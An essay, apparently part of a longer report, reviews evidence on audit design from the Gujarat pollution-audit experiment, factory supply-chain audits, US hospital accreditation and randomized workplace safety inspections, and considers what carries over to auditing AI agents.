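Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

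Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings, because plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a full set of readings at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly chose the other half for a new system:

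- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare what the auditors reported with what the plants were emitting.

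| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to the recheck | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false passes. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as above the limit for boiler dust, while the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where someone inventing a number might put it to avoid attention.

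Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution under the new one. The new system therefore can't have succeeded just by attracting more honest or more skilled auditors. The legal limits, measuring methods and regulator were also the same for both groups. The researchers changed little except who chose, paid and checked the auditors, which makes the Gujarat experiment the best evidence that an audit's effect depends on its design.

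### From honest reports to cleaner water

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that hadn't filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. The average reading at those plants was 191, and the legal limit was 30.

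Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, apparently because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest, and many of them stayed above the limit.

The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings below 1.5 times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to be punished even if its auditor reported honestly, which gave it little reason to spend money on filters.

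The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. Capping the most extreme readings also shrinks the effect on pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. In each year, roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, and many employers in New York likewise posted none.

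The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Locked exits

Large clothing, toy and electronics brands also send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, all done by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

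Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when somebody on the team had audited the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also recorded fewer. In interviews, auditors said most factory workers were women, who talked more openly to female auditors. An assurer might similarly learn more about the bank's agent by including a Polish speaker on the team.

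The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between good and bad factories don't explain these results. The brand nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that the factory's record didn't affect the decision. But unlike in Gujarat, where engineers did rechecks, nobody rechecked these factories. A returning auditor may have overlooked some violations, or the factory may have fixed them.

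Averages like these are a poor guide to rare disasters. In 2012, auditors certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, against SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of them. The fire shows that clear criteria aren't enough, because even when anyone can check whether a door opens, a manager can unlock it for the auditor's visit. A single fire can't show how often certificates are wrong.

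The following year, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 factory workers. A certificate like the one in Karachi doesn't oblige anybody to pay for repairs, but after the collapse, according to Short and colleagues, many global retailers accepted a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers.

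### Do fewer patients die in accredited hospitals?

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, can buy accreditation from a private organisation or have a state agency inspect them. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using about 4.2 million admissions. (This is a different Lam from the one behind the criterion audit.)

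| Result, adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical patients who died within 30 days | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Surgical patients who died within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Medical patients readmitted within 30 days | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Surgical patients readmitted within 30 days | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

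Only one of the four differences in deaths and readmissions, the one in medical readmissions, passed the preset threshold for statistical significance. Patients were slightly happier with the state-inspected hospitals.

The results suggest that private accreditation achieves little more than public inspection does. They don't show whether hospitals would do as well without either, because every hospital in the study had an outside examination of some kind.

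The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, disputes even the narrower conclusion. The American College of Surgeons' column *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) sets out the Commission's objections. It notes that 403 of the hospitals the Commission accredits had at least 400 beds, compared with four of the state-inspected ones. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing records didn't show how ill each patient was. By the column's calculation, a difference of 0.4 percentage points among three million medical patients would also mean 12,000 fewer deaths.

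Hospitals pay the Commission for accreditation, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection about size is serious. The figure of 12,000 is much less certain. It assumes that accreditation caused the difference, and the study's margin of error runs from about 3,000 to 24,000. Richer hospitals may also be more likely to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is.

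Some other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 15 studies that found benefits for patients and five that found none. Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that followed the standards closely with hospitals that didn't, so good management, rather than accreditation, could explain both the compliance and the lower death rates. The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* found a significant difference between two accreditors on one of 24 measures, about what chance would produce.

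*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoided most of these problems by comparing each hospital with itself. The Joint Commission doesn't announce its visits, so patients who arrive during one should be much like those who arrive a week or two earlier or later. At 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted during a visit died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the surrounding weeks.

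After adjustment, the death rate was 0.12 percentage points lower during visits, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted then. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice that size. Death rates returned to normal after the visits. Staff apparently took more care only while outsiders were watching.

### Inspectors who can punish

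Government safety inspections differ from assurance, but they are a useful comparison because the organisation that finds a problem can also penalise the company for it.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

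The researchers used insurance claims to count injuries, rather than firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs. After federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Better records after an audit could distort counts of AI incidents in the same way.

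A larger federal trial found a weaker effect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered an inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

However, inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces chosen by the lottery, and they also visited 24% of the others within a few years. Dividing the 3% by the difference between those shares gives a rough effect of 5% per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, and calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces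 better.

### Why volunteers look safer

Voluntary schemes are harder to judge. The federal safety agency also runs a programme for employers with good safety records, and it reports that members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industry. But as Levine pointed out, employers must have a below-average injury rate to join.

If 100 firms that each had ten injuries a year adopted the programme's methods, and the methods did nothing, 50 firms might by luck have eight injuries the following year and the other 50 might have 12. Only the firms whose injuries fell would be allowed to join, so the programme could truthfully announce that its members' injuries fell by 20%. An AI certificate that depends on a test score could mislead in the same way if some agents pass by luck.

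The selection effect can make companies certified to ISO 9001 (quality management) or ISO 14001 (environmental management) look better, even though neither standard requires a company to beat its industry's average. The same is probably true of ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Matching each certified company with a similar uncertified one accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A fairer test would include every company that began preparing for a certificate, even those that failed or gave up.

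### What carries over to AI?

In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers who rechecked their work measured the same pollutants by the same methods, against limits set by law. Some AI assurance could work similarly. For example, two testers can send the bank's agent the same 600 fraud reports in Polish and count how many it misses. Rechecking should be easier than in Gujarat because a supplier can often keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, whereas pollution could change between the two visits. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to pay for checks on the quality of audits and to publish the results.

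Rechecking audits helps less where nobody has agreed what to measure. If two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model might one day cause a catastrophe, a conflicting second opinion doesn't show who did poor work. Researchers also can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, whereas they can count injuries or deaths in hospital.

AI products also change faster than factories. A guard fitted to a dangerous machine may protect workers for years, which might be why the Californian inspections had a lasting effect. A repair to the bank's agent in late June might stop working on 1 July, when the supplier changes the model. AI agents therefore need examining more often than factories, and the hospital visits suggest that some of these examinations should be unannounced. Automated tests could do this fairly cheaply, provided that the supplier can't learn the test messages in advance.

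The largest difference may be in the penalties, since no regulator cuts off an AI supplier's electricity when its agent misses fraud reports. Banks could put pressure on suppliers by refusing to buy, but the Gujarat results suggest that suppliers would respond only where they expected a refusal. If banks reject only agents that miss more than 10% of fraud reports, a supplier whose agent misses 4.5% of Polish fraud reports has little reason to fix it.

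Someone could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI agents by assigning and paying auditors centrally for a random half of the suppliers, then testing every agent six months later. Suppose that agents miss an average of 4% of fraud reports, with a standard deviation of four percentage points between suppliers, and that better audits would cut the average to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, each group would need about

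16 × (standard deviation / effect)² = 16 × (4 / 1)² = 256 suppliers.

That total is slightly more than the 473 plants in Gujarat, and could be feasible for customer-service agents. It would be impossible for developers of the most capable models, because there are only a few such developers.
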